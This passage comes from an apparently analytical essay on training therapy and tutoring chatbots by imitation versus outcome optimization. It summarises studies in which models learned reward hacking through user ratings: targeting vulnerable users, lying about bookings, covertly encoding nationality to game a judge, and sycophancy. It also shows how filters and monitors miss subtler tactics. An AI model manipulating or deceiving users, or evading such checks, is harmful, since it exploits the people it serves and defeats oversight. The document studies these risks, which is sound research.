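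0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.04

standard deviations. Much of the potential benefit of fitting the individual therefore depends on how well anyone can tell individuals apart.

### What it costs to learn who benefits

Telling people apart by their outcomes takes a great deal of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

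people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, that is about 390 per group. Confirming the 0.04 benefit from matching would take about 9,800.

Learning whether a method works better for one kind of person than another is harder still. Suppose a trial contains equal numbers of beginners and experienced students. Each subgroup has half the participants, so the variance of its estimated effect is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one subgroup's effect from the other's adds the two variances, so the variance of the difference is four times that of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the subgroups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size, or nearly 1,600 in each arm of the trial. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes nearly 6,300 in each arm.

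The Taipei trial had about 385 students in each arm. Adaptive practice raised beginners' scores by 0.215 standard deviations and those of students who already knew some Python by 0.008. This difference of 0.21 could easily be due to chance, because the reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.14. The trial is therefore weak evidence that only beginners benefit, although Chung and colleagues say that a direct test of the interaction gave results consistent with the subgroup estimates.

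A model could instead try to learn from one client by alternating two approaches from week to week. If the client's weekly scores vary independently around a stable level, and the better approach raises them by a full standard deviation, 16 weeks of each would be enough to detect the difference. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would take 15 years. It would also require each approach's effect to end with its week, whereas the effects of good therapy are supposed to last.

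Outcome optimization therefore has to pool data from many similar people, as Piette's system was designed to do. The objection that imitation learns only an average applies to it too. Both methods condition on the available information about the client, but imitation learns what practitioners did with similar people, while outcome optimization learns what helped them, if the data include enough of them.

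Practitioners also see far too few patients to learn from long-term results which ones need a different approach. The therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' study had an average of 39 patients each. A model gains little by copying practitioners' judgment about who needs a different approach, unless that judgment comes from large trials.

### How often researchers test the fit

Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that the studies rarely connect adaptation to results. They checked each study for an explicit estimate of what the student knows, a tutor that uses the estimate to choose what to do, a teaching strategy and a measured result.

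| What the study included | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| A teaching strategy | 62 |
| A result for the student or the task | 34 |
| An estimate of the student's state | 20 |
| An action that depends on that estimate | 14 |
| All four together | 9 |

Of the 20 tutors that estimate the student's state, 14 act on it. The larger gap is between adapting and measuring the results. Even the nine studies with all four parts don't necessarily show that adaptation helped, because the measured result could be success on a task instead of learning, and the audit didn't require a comparison with a tutor that treats every student alike. The categories also involve judgment, so nine is only a rough count of the studies that connected all four parts.

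*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports tests of two ways to respond when students make mistakes. Adding a personalized explanation of the error to a generic one didn't detectably improve learning, and neither kind of explanation reliably did better than showing only the correct answer. A tutor that stepped in after every error and guided the student to the right answer did improve learning on the practiced skills. But its students also practiced for nearly twice as long, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

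## How optimizing outcomes can teach manipulation

A model that learns which approach helps a particular client can, by the same process, learn which approach gets a high score from that client. It can most easily score well without helping when the client supplies the score, because a conversation can change how the client judges things. Reinforcement learning relies on the score, so it cannot distinguish a client who is better off from one who only answers differently.

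### When the judge changes

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe the problem with a dynamic-reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a situation *s*, an action *a* and one fixed rule for scoring what happens. The dynamic-reward model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects their judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the situation. It leads from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′) with probability

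T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and earns a score of R(s, a, s′; θ). Because θ appears in the score, the same person can score the same event differently before and after a change of mind.

Suppose an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps earns

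−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third step on. A system that optimizes over more than two steps therefore gets the highest total by converting Bob immediately, even though he didn't want this at the start.

When later rewards are discounted, conversion takes more steps to produce a positive total reward. With a discount factor of 0.6, the total is −4 after three steps and 17.6 after four. With a factor of 0.5 or less, it never becomes positive.

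So far Bob has scored each step as it happened. The total changes greatly if a different Bob does the scoring.

| Whose judgment counts | Total for three steps of conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob before the first step | −300 |
| Bob at each step | 100 |
| Bob after the last step | 300 |

When only Bob's final judgment counts, converting him is rewarded even with a horizon of one step. Similarly, a client who reports after three months how much coaching helped is judging the coach by standards the coach may have changed. The wait gives the coach more time to change them.

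A developer could try to remedy this by using the client's original judgment throughout, but that can trap the client in that judgment. Carroll and colleagues imagine a developer who learns what Charlie currently wants from a therapy chatbot, then trains the chatbot to satisfy those wants over many simulated conversations. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Charlie again every few months may not help, since the chatbot may have kept him in a state of mind in which he still wants the same things. Therapy often aims to change the judgments that this method holds fixed, such as a patient's conviction that they can't cope.

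Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. A patient might score the first exposure therapy session at −100 and, once less afraid, score every later one at +100. The calculation is the same as Bob's, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which change is legitimate.

One proposal from Carroll and colleagues allows an AI's influence only if every version of the person would prefer the results to having no AI at all. Bob before his conversion would object, so the system must leave him alone. Exposure therapy could pass this test if the patient, even when most frightened, thought recovery would be worth the distress. But if the patient considered recovery worthless at their lowest point, the therapy would fail the test, and the chatbot would have to withhold treatment that the recovered patient would be grateful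 for. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings, doing nothing may be the only policy the rule allows.

### Three effects of the horizon

Carroll and colleagues identify three ways in which the horizon affects influence, and not all of them favor a short horizon, so shortening it may not be a simpler way to prevent manipulation.

An AI trained with a short horizon can't learn patient teaching or manipulation, because both take more steps than the horizon includes. With a horizon of one session, an AI tutor can't learn to spend four sessions preparing a student for a difficult proof, or making the student distrust every other source of help.

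A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence someone, even when the system is able to. The system can convert Bob in one step but gains from doing so only after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

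Even a small difference in ratings can reward a coach for making clients dependent. Suppose an independent client rates each session 4.0 and a dependent client rates each one 4.5, but the coach loses a total of 3 rating points while making a client dependent. Creating dependence then gives the coach a higher total rating if more than six sessions follow.

The third effect favors a long horizon, because some influence earns reward immediately and does its damage later. A coach that flatters might get a rating of 5 today and 2 in every later session as the client loses trust, while an honest coach gets 4 each time. The flattering coach has the higher rating after one session, but after two sessions its total is 7 and the honest coach's is 8. Clickbait follows the same pattern, and Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

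A longer horizon therefore discourages influence that people later resent and score badly. It does not discourage influence that leaves people content with how they were changed, and may give the model an incentive to use such influence.

### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users in four settings to test what a language model learns when its reward comes from the people it talks to.

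| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Encourage harmful habits such as gambling |
| Booking travel or events | 2 | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | Leave out the dangers, so that more users made the harmful choice |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

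The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all of these conversations. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only examples marked good or bad, much like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings real users give.

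Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and said it was proud of her.

In early experiments, the researchers trained the model only by having it imitate the best-rated conversations from each round. This gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so repeated selection offers little protection against manipulation. If the developer keeps the top sixteenth each time, a behavior that appears in one conversation in a thousand could spread to all of them in three rounds.

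### Finding the vulnerable users

These results assumed that every user would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, since many people value an uncomfortable truth, so they repeated the experiment with a mix of users. Vulnerable users had background notes suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their bad habits. The other users had notes suggesting that they made their own decisions, and they did not reward such encouragement.

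Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A small minority of vulnerable users is enough to teach a model manipulation. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
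| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Advises everyone honestly | 6.96 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 7.04 |

Targeting the vulnerable users gets the highest average rating, so training favors it if the model can recognize them. The average is only 0.08 higher than with honest advice for everyone, and a developer watching it would see a slight improvement. The model also doesn't have to be certain that a user is vulnerable. With these ratings, encouragement gets a higher expected rating than honest advice whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

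The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the background notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, it targeted people by their favorite color when color was the only difference in their notes. When the two groups began with identical information, the model had to tell them apart through conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. A therapist trained on outcomes needs the same skill at learning about people through conversation to find out how to help a reserved client.

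### Why the safeguards disappointed

Williams and colleagues tried mixing examples of safe behavior into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safe. Those tests were already poor at detecting harmful models, since the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

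The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version they tried was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

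A filter can produce this shift by catching blatant tactics more often than subtle ones. Suppose a lie earns 3 extra rating points and a discouraging hint earns 1, but the filter removes 90% of conversations containing the lie and only 10% of those containing the hint. After filtering, the lie adds 0.3 points on average and the hint adds 0.9, so training now favors the hint.

These experiments rewarded models for user feedback that came within one or two replies, and no one measured whether users were better off months later. The results are strong evidence against using ratings as the outcome, but they don't show what a model would learn from relapse rates or exam results.

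They also don't show how often real people would reward such behavior, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback. When the team tried horizons of up to 10 steps, training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful than with one or two steps. The argument that longer horizons teach language models slower manipulation is still mainly theoretical.

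### Judging after the consequences

A supporter of outcome training can answer that Williams and colleagues asked for feedback too early. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *RLHS* and test a remedy. People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort their prediction. With the RLHS method, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

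In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see all the details of three products. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. If the shopper bought nothing, the true utility was 0, and if the purchase didn't meet the requirement, it was −1. For a suitable purchase, it was

utility = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

A shopper who paid $800 when a suitable television cost $600 would therefore have a utility of 0.75.

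Language models played the shoppers and evaluators during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the evaluator had the benefit of hindsight, learning whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement before rating the conversation, both satisfaction and utility rose.

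Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
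| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although people advised by the one trained on immediate feedback would on average have done better to buy nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. A developer could treat a missing correlation as a warning sign, and check from time to time whether the clients who give the best ratings also do best later.

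The simulated outcome has an advantage over the evaluator's own prediction because Liang and colleagues keep the simulator from seeing the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can make the simulated television better. But the simulator can still overestimate the benefits of some advice, and training may then favor that advice. The surrogate index has the same weakness.

Hindsight worked well here partly because the shopper's requirement stayed fixed. The chatbot could mislead the shopper about a television, but it couldn't make them stop wanting 8K, and they discovered the lie once they had the television. A coach, however, can change what a client wants, and a client who has learned to expect less from life may look back with real satisfaction. Hindsight protects against false beliefs that later events correct, but not against false beliefs that are never tested or changes in the standard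 a person judges by.

### When approval comes from outcomes

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows another way judging by consequences can fail. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented data in which nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, so the model could decide more accurately by covertly encoding nationality in the rewritten text.

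MONA prevented this when another language model judged the rewriting without seeing the result. The researchers then based approval on outcomes instead. A frozen copy of the model made a loan decision from each rewritten application, and the rewriting was approved if that decision was correct. Gaming returned, even though the training was still myopic. The model learned to describe applicants more or less favorably depending on their nationality, and this influenced the frozen copy's decisions.

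Farquhar and colleagues regard the work by Liang and colleagues as a treatment for sycophancy, a single-step form of gaming, but warn that judging actions in hindsight can bring back multi-step gaming. For future systems that outperform people, they expect it to be safer to judge actions by foresight and use other methods to catch single-step gaming.

The two experiments are compatible because the feedback failed in different ways. In the shopping experiment, immediate ratings misrepresented the outcome, and hindsight corrected them. In the loan experiment, the outcome measure was accurate, since the decisions did match the data more often. The problem was how the model achieved this, and a more accurate measure would have rewarded that method just as much.

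### Who supplies the measure

A developer who wants to train on outcomes can reduce the first problem by choosing a measure the system can't easily influence. The four obvious measures differ mainly in who supplies the result.

| Measure | Who supplies it | How a system could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The client | Persuade the client that they have improved, or lower their standards |
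| Continued use | The client, by coming back | Make the client dependent, or leave the problem unsolved |
| Independent assessment | A trained outsider | Prepare the client for the assessment, or convince the client, who then convinces the assessor |
| Later exam | Outsiders who set and grade it | Teach only what the exam tests, or discourage weak students from taking it |

The system's words can influence its reward most directly when the reward is based on self-report. Self-report is still hard to do without, because only the client can report some things that matter, such as whether life feels worth living. The order of the table therefore doesn't reflect how important the results are.

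Continued use may be even worse for this purpose. A client whose problem a coach solves in 10 sessions stops coming, while a client who comes to depend on the coach may stay for 40. If each session earned a reward, the total would be four times as large for the coaching that failed. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimize forms of user feedback. They suggest that training for engagement could have contributed to one of these cases, but don't establish that it did.

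An outside assessor helps only to the extent that the assessment doesn't repeat the client's opinion. A simple formula makes this precise:

score = F + kB

Here *F* is how well the client really functions, *B* is how much the client overestimates it, and *k* is the share of that overestimate that reaches the score. Suppose an hour of practice adds 2 points to *F*, and an hour of persuasion adds 5 points to *B*. Persuasion then raises the score more whenever 5*k* is greater than 2, so *k* has to stay below 0.4 for practice to raise it more.

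With self-report, *k* is 1 and the coach spends every hour on persuasion. If an assessor interviews the client and half of the overestimate is included in the score, persuasion still adds more points than practice, 2.5 compared with 2. If the assessor watches how the client behaves and only a tenth is included, practice adds more, 2 compared with 0.5. A measure can work even if persuasion affects it, as long as helping the client raises the score faster.

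But the limit on *k* depends on the system's skill. If a later model can add 25 points to *B* in an hour, persuasion earns 2.5 points even when the assessment registers only a tenth of that gain. The assessment that worked for the earlier model would then reward the wrong behavior. Developers would need to recheck their outcome measures whenever the model becomes more persuasive.

An exam that outsiders write and grade can bring *k* close to zero, but a tutor can still affect who takes it. Suppose five students would score 80 and five would score 40, for an average of 60. If the tutor discourages two of the weaker students until they drop out, the average rises to 65 although nobody has learned more. The developer can prevent this by counting every student who started the course and giving those who miss the exam a low score.

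### Harmful means to a good result

An accurate measure of outcomes can still reward harmful methods. Suppose honest encouragement raises a student's exam score by 6 points, while frightening the student about failure raises it by 8. Both gains are real and correctly measured. Training on the exam score favors frightening the student, because the score doesn't reflect what made the student work harder.

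An AI trained to optimize outcomes could learn manipulation in the full sense. A tutor might invent a story about a former student whose life fell apart after a poor grade. The student studies harder, passes and is better off by the chosen measure, but would object if they learned the story was false. A therapist could similarly keep a patient sober by exploiting their fear of losing their children. In the outcome data, the therapist would score worse if the patient later relapsed, but not for exploiting that fear.

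The developer can penalize the harm in the reward. If fear also raises the student's anxiety by 10 points, and each point lowers the reward by 0.3, the frightening tutor gets a reward of 8 − 3 = 5 and the encouraging one gets 6. This works for harms the developer has thought to measure, but a tutor that uses guilt instead might leave the anxiety score unchanged.

Developers could also inspect the means directly, but the booking experiment shows that a filter can push a model toward tactics the filter misses. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. A monitor looking for hostile motives would have found mostly kind ones, though this is weak evidence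 of intent because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

Developers could also take a sample of finished courses, explain to the clients what the model did and why training favored it, and record whether they object. Clients whom the model has changed may approve of almost anything, as Bob does after his conversion, so new clients should see the same explanations before they start. A tactic that both groups accept is less likely to be manipulation. Exposure therapy should usually pass because it still works when therapists explain it in advance, whereas the invented story about the former student works only if nobody explains it.

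### How much influence there is to find

The danger from a flawed measure also depends on how much a conversation can change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes.

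The human experts included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

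The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. Outcome training that rewarded a model for changing someone's mind would therefore do little to favor true claims over false ones.

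The researchers instructed these models to persuade but did not train them on how listeners reacted. A model trained on those reactions might find even more effective methods. The results concern political opinions and donations among strangers, so they can't show how easily a chatbot could change what a client believes about their own progress.

Other 2026 experiments suggest what such a model could learn from. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when no one had instructed the model to persuade them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded people's beliefs after each of four turns of argument with GPT-5. People differed in how their beliefs changed from turn to turn and in which rhetorical strategies moved them. A system with access to such reactions could adjust its approach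 during the conversation.

In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated clients and a language model as the judge, models were also much more persuasive with access to the client's full profile. Stronger models kept improving over six turns, while weaker ones leveled off sooner. Therapists and tutors need a detailed history to do their work well, so a developer who withheld this information to make a model less persuasive would also make its help worse.

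The effect of persuasion fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Measuring outcomes months after a single conversation would therefore reward persuasion much less than a rating taken at the end would, but it would still give full credit for a skill that the client still uses.

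A coach, however, talks to the same client repeatedly and could renew the effect shortly before the assessment. Researchers are starting to collect data on repeated contact. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same AI model in four weekly conversations. Until there is better evidence on how long the effects of repeated persuasion last, an assessor should wait until well after the last session, and the model should not be able to find out the assessment date.

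## How imitation can pass on manipulation

Hiding the assessment date makes no difference to a model trained only by imitation, because no assessment enters its training. Such a model earns nothing by manipulating a client, but it may do so anyway, for any of four reasons:

1. The practitioners it copies sometimes manipulate people.
2. It picked up manipulative habits from general text before it saw any practitioner's work.
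3. It learns to pursue a practitioner's goal, by means the practitioner wouldn't use.
4. A developer later trains it with reinforcement learning.

### Manipulation in the recorded sessions

Practitioners sometimes pressure clients, flatter them or encourage them to stay dependent, and an AI that imitates them faithfully will do the same. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that this problem comes from the data, so nobody can find it by looking only at the training objective. They still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

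In the coaching example, plain imitation keeps persuasion (action C) at 1% of sessions. That average could come from every coach persuading at random in 1% of sessions, in which case fewer than one client in 200 would experience it more than once in ten sessions. It could also come from one coach in a hundred persuading every time, in which case 1% of clients would experience it in all ten.

A model that remembers earlier sessions will reproduce the second pattern. Once it has persuaded a client, its best prediction is more persuasion, because only that coach's courses began with persuasion. The coach might see a few dozen clients, but a chatbot with a million clients would treat 10,000 of them the way the coach does.

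The developer can leave out that coach's recordings, or write new sessions as Therabot's team did. Filtering also works better in imitation training than in training on user feedback. If an archive of 1,000 sessions contains 10 with persuasion and reviewers remove nine of them, the share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, their model turned to subtler tactics that still earned reward. An imitating model isn't trained on reward, so filtering doesn't push it toward tactics that reviewers overlook. But any subtle manipulation they miss in the recordings will remain about as common as before.

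AI reviewers may miss a good deal of manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on detecting manipulative text. Their scores ranged from 65.2% to 89.7%, and they were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines a person's autonomy. Newer models may do better, but this weakness matters for therapy, where a practitioner can foster dependence without saying anything false or hostile.

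### What the base model brings

Most developers of therapy chatbots start from a base model that has learned to predict a huge amount of general text, including flattery, sales talk and fiction with manipulative characters. They then train it to imitate example replies, and often train it on people's preferences afterward.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each of these stages in three small open models. The table shows averages across the models. In the opinion test, a score of 50% would mean that a model agreed and disagreed with users equally often.

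| Behavior | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The base models were already sycophantic. On personal advice, the category closest to coaching, the sycophancy score rose by 31 points between the base model and the end of imitation training, then barely changed. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A developer could therefore end up with a flattering chatbot without ever collecting user ratings.

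To find out where the sycophancy came from, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of replies for the model to imitate. Datasets about personas tended to score higher than others, and the highest-scoring ones often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad".

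This doesn't prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy. Artificially strengthening the pattern made two of the models much more sycophantic, but had little effect on the third at the chosen setting.

The small models' flattery may have originated in preference training rather than imitation, because many of the example replies they learned from came from larger models that had already gone through that training. Developers should therefore check who wrote their demonstrations. Tahir's therapy dialogues, for example, came from a language model, and such dialogues could pass on the model's habits along with the therapy.

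Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why researchers disagree about base models. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families, and separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a user's claim moved it:

push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

The lead is the logarithm of the odds of the model's own answer against the one the user suggests. A model with a lead of 3 favors its own answer by about 20 to 1. If the user's suggestion lowers the lead by 2, the model keeps its answer, but it would have switched if its lead had been 1. Training after the base stage made leads roughly 2 to 20 times as large. The later models therefore changed their answers less often when a question included a wrong suggestion, although they didn't give the suggestion less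 weight.

When the user challenged an answer by writing, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Later versions, including those trained only by imitation, gave them up more often. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been firmest, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained by imitation gave in most often and preference training reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 family, each further stage of training made it worse.

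Yang and colleagues' base models gave in far more readily, perhaps because the simulated users went on to offer justifications and citations rather than just objecting. Clients often object without giving a reason, especially when a therapist has just pointed out something unwelcome. A model that has learned to back down in response will drop a useful observation, even though nobody rewarded it for pleasing the client.

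*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes sycophancy more to preference training, which can favor agreeable replies, and proposes a way to stop that training from increasing agreement with users. The two accounts are compatible, because preference training can strengthen a habit that an earlier stage created. Yang and colleagues also found that the replies people preferred activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did. In some training recipes, such as the one behind the GPT-4o update, preference training may strengthen the habit a lot.

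Sycophancy isn't always manipulation, since a model may agree with users without exploiting them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 released models for a wider range of tactics in 13,000 conversations with a simulated user. Flattery and fostering dependence were most frequent in emotional-support conversations, while flat denial of facts never occurred. Every model had already completed its training, so we can't tell from the results what imitation contributed. A hidden instruction also gave each model an objective to pursue, which may have encouraged manipulation.

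### Copying the goal instead of the acts

A model could predict a coach's replies by learning what she does in each kind of situation. It could also predict them by learning what she is trying to achieve and working out how to achieve it, but then it might find methods she would never use.

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised this concern about AI in general. He argued that if a flexible model favors simple explanations and imitates human decisions, it should learn something close to the planning behind those decisions, but probably not exactly the same process. For instance, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the model might learn the same kind of planning without the limit. Such a planner could seek things useful for almost any goal, such as more influence. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. He said that errors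 in imitation might be fairly harmless, and that developers might be able to rule out models that plan.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025), Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger's argument, which they take to depend on the idea that "accomplish X optimally" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would". They respond that a model has to account for all of its training data, and that a model that acted like a person in most situations and like a perfect optimizer in a few would be strangely cumbersome. Human effort also looks nothing like perfect optimization. Someone may agonize for hours over the wording of a paper, but nobody takes over the world to get it right. An advanced learning algorithm should make any small change that would make the model's account of human behavior more accurate.

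The coaching example supports part of this reply, since a model that favored persuasion to raise self-reports would have a higher training loss than one that matched the coaches. Every recording of a coach passing up an effective tactic is evidence that the coach isn't simply maximizing the result.

Cohen and Hutter's paper is about human extinction, though, and its basic argument doesn't extend to everyday manipulation. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did would be a very poor imitation of any human. But practitioners sometimes flatter and pressure people, so a model that flatters a client may be an excellent imitation.

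Some people worry that a model imitating human text could carry out a takeover while continuing a story about a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work. But human authors can write a sentence that makes a lonely person feel guilty for ending a conversation, and that sentence could work just as well when a model writes it in a chat.

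They recommend that regulators not apply restrictions meant for long-term planning agents to imitation learners. This may be sensible for extinction risk, but it is no reason to supervise an AI therapist less closely.

Krueger's example about limited planning has a plausible everyday version. Suppose the recordings cover only the first 12 sessions of coaching, and none shows a course ending. A model trying to make the client confident by the end of the course might then give exactly the same replies as one trying to keep the client feeling confident for as long as possible, in which case both would have the same training loss. After session 12, a model that had learned the open-ended goal might discourage the client from leaving.

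Recordings of final sessions could correct this. Suppose a coach's decision to end the course has a probability of 0.9 under the limited goal and 0.01 under the open-ended one. Each recorded ending then makes the limited goal 90 times as likely relative to the other. Even if the open-ended goal began ten times as likely because it was simpler, two endings would leave the odds against it at

(90 × 90) / 10 = 810

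to 1. This works only if the model is choosing between those two explanations, and neither Krueger nor Cohen and Hutter offer experiments that show what a real imitator would learn.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Arguments that imitation is safe apply to a model only until a developer starts training it with reinforcement learning. After that, a tactic can become more common because it earned a reward, whether or not practitioners use it.

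Developers usually limit the change by penalizing the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. They train it to maximize

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ imitator)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's choices have moved from the imitator's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each action's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table applies this to the coaching example, with self-reported progress as the reward.

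| Penalty | Share with action C | Self-reported progress | Independently assessed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1% | 62.2 | 61.8 |
| β = 10 | 5% | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| β = 5 | 20% | 67.9 | 59.8 |
| β = 2 | 96% | 79.4 | 41.0 |

Clients do slightly better with a strong penalty than under imitation, because the model mostly replaces reassurance with rehearsal. As the penalty weakens, persuasion becomes the main technique while self-reported progress keeps rising, as it does when selection gets stricter.

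The penalty has a further weakness, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically. In practice, the penalty compares the new model with an imitation of the trusted person, and the imitation is uncertain about what that person would never do. The penalty would be more reliable if it compared the new model with the person directly.

Suppose a good coach would never threaten a client to get a better report. Compared with the coach herself, any use of threats would carry an infinite penalty. But a model that has seen a limited number of her sessions can't completely rule threats out, and might give them a probability of 1 in 10,000. The penalty for threatening every client is then only

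β × ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2β

or about 18 points when β is 2. If threats raised self-reports from 65 to 90, the extra 25 points would more than cover the penalty.

The remedy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is a pessimistic imitator, which gives weight only to actions it is confident the person it imitates might take and asks for help when it is unsure. A therapy chatbot of this kind might need a clinician on call indefinitely. The paper acknowledges that this oversight could be a significant drawback.

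How much later training changes a real model depends on the methods used. Williams and colleagues' experiments show that training on user feedback can quickly teach a well-behaved model to manipulate simulated users. Rewards that have nothing to do with pleasing users can also make a model agree with them more. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are typically given for answers that a program can check. But preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to back down in Yao and colleagues' tests. Testing the imitating model for safety therefore can't replace testing the model that clients will use.

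### Safeguards that copying leaves out

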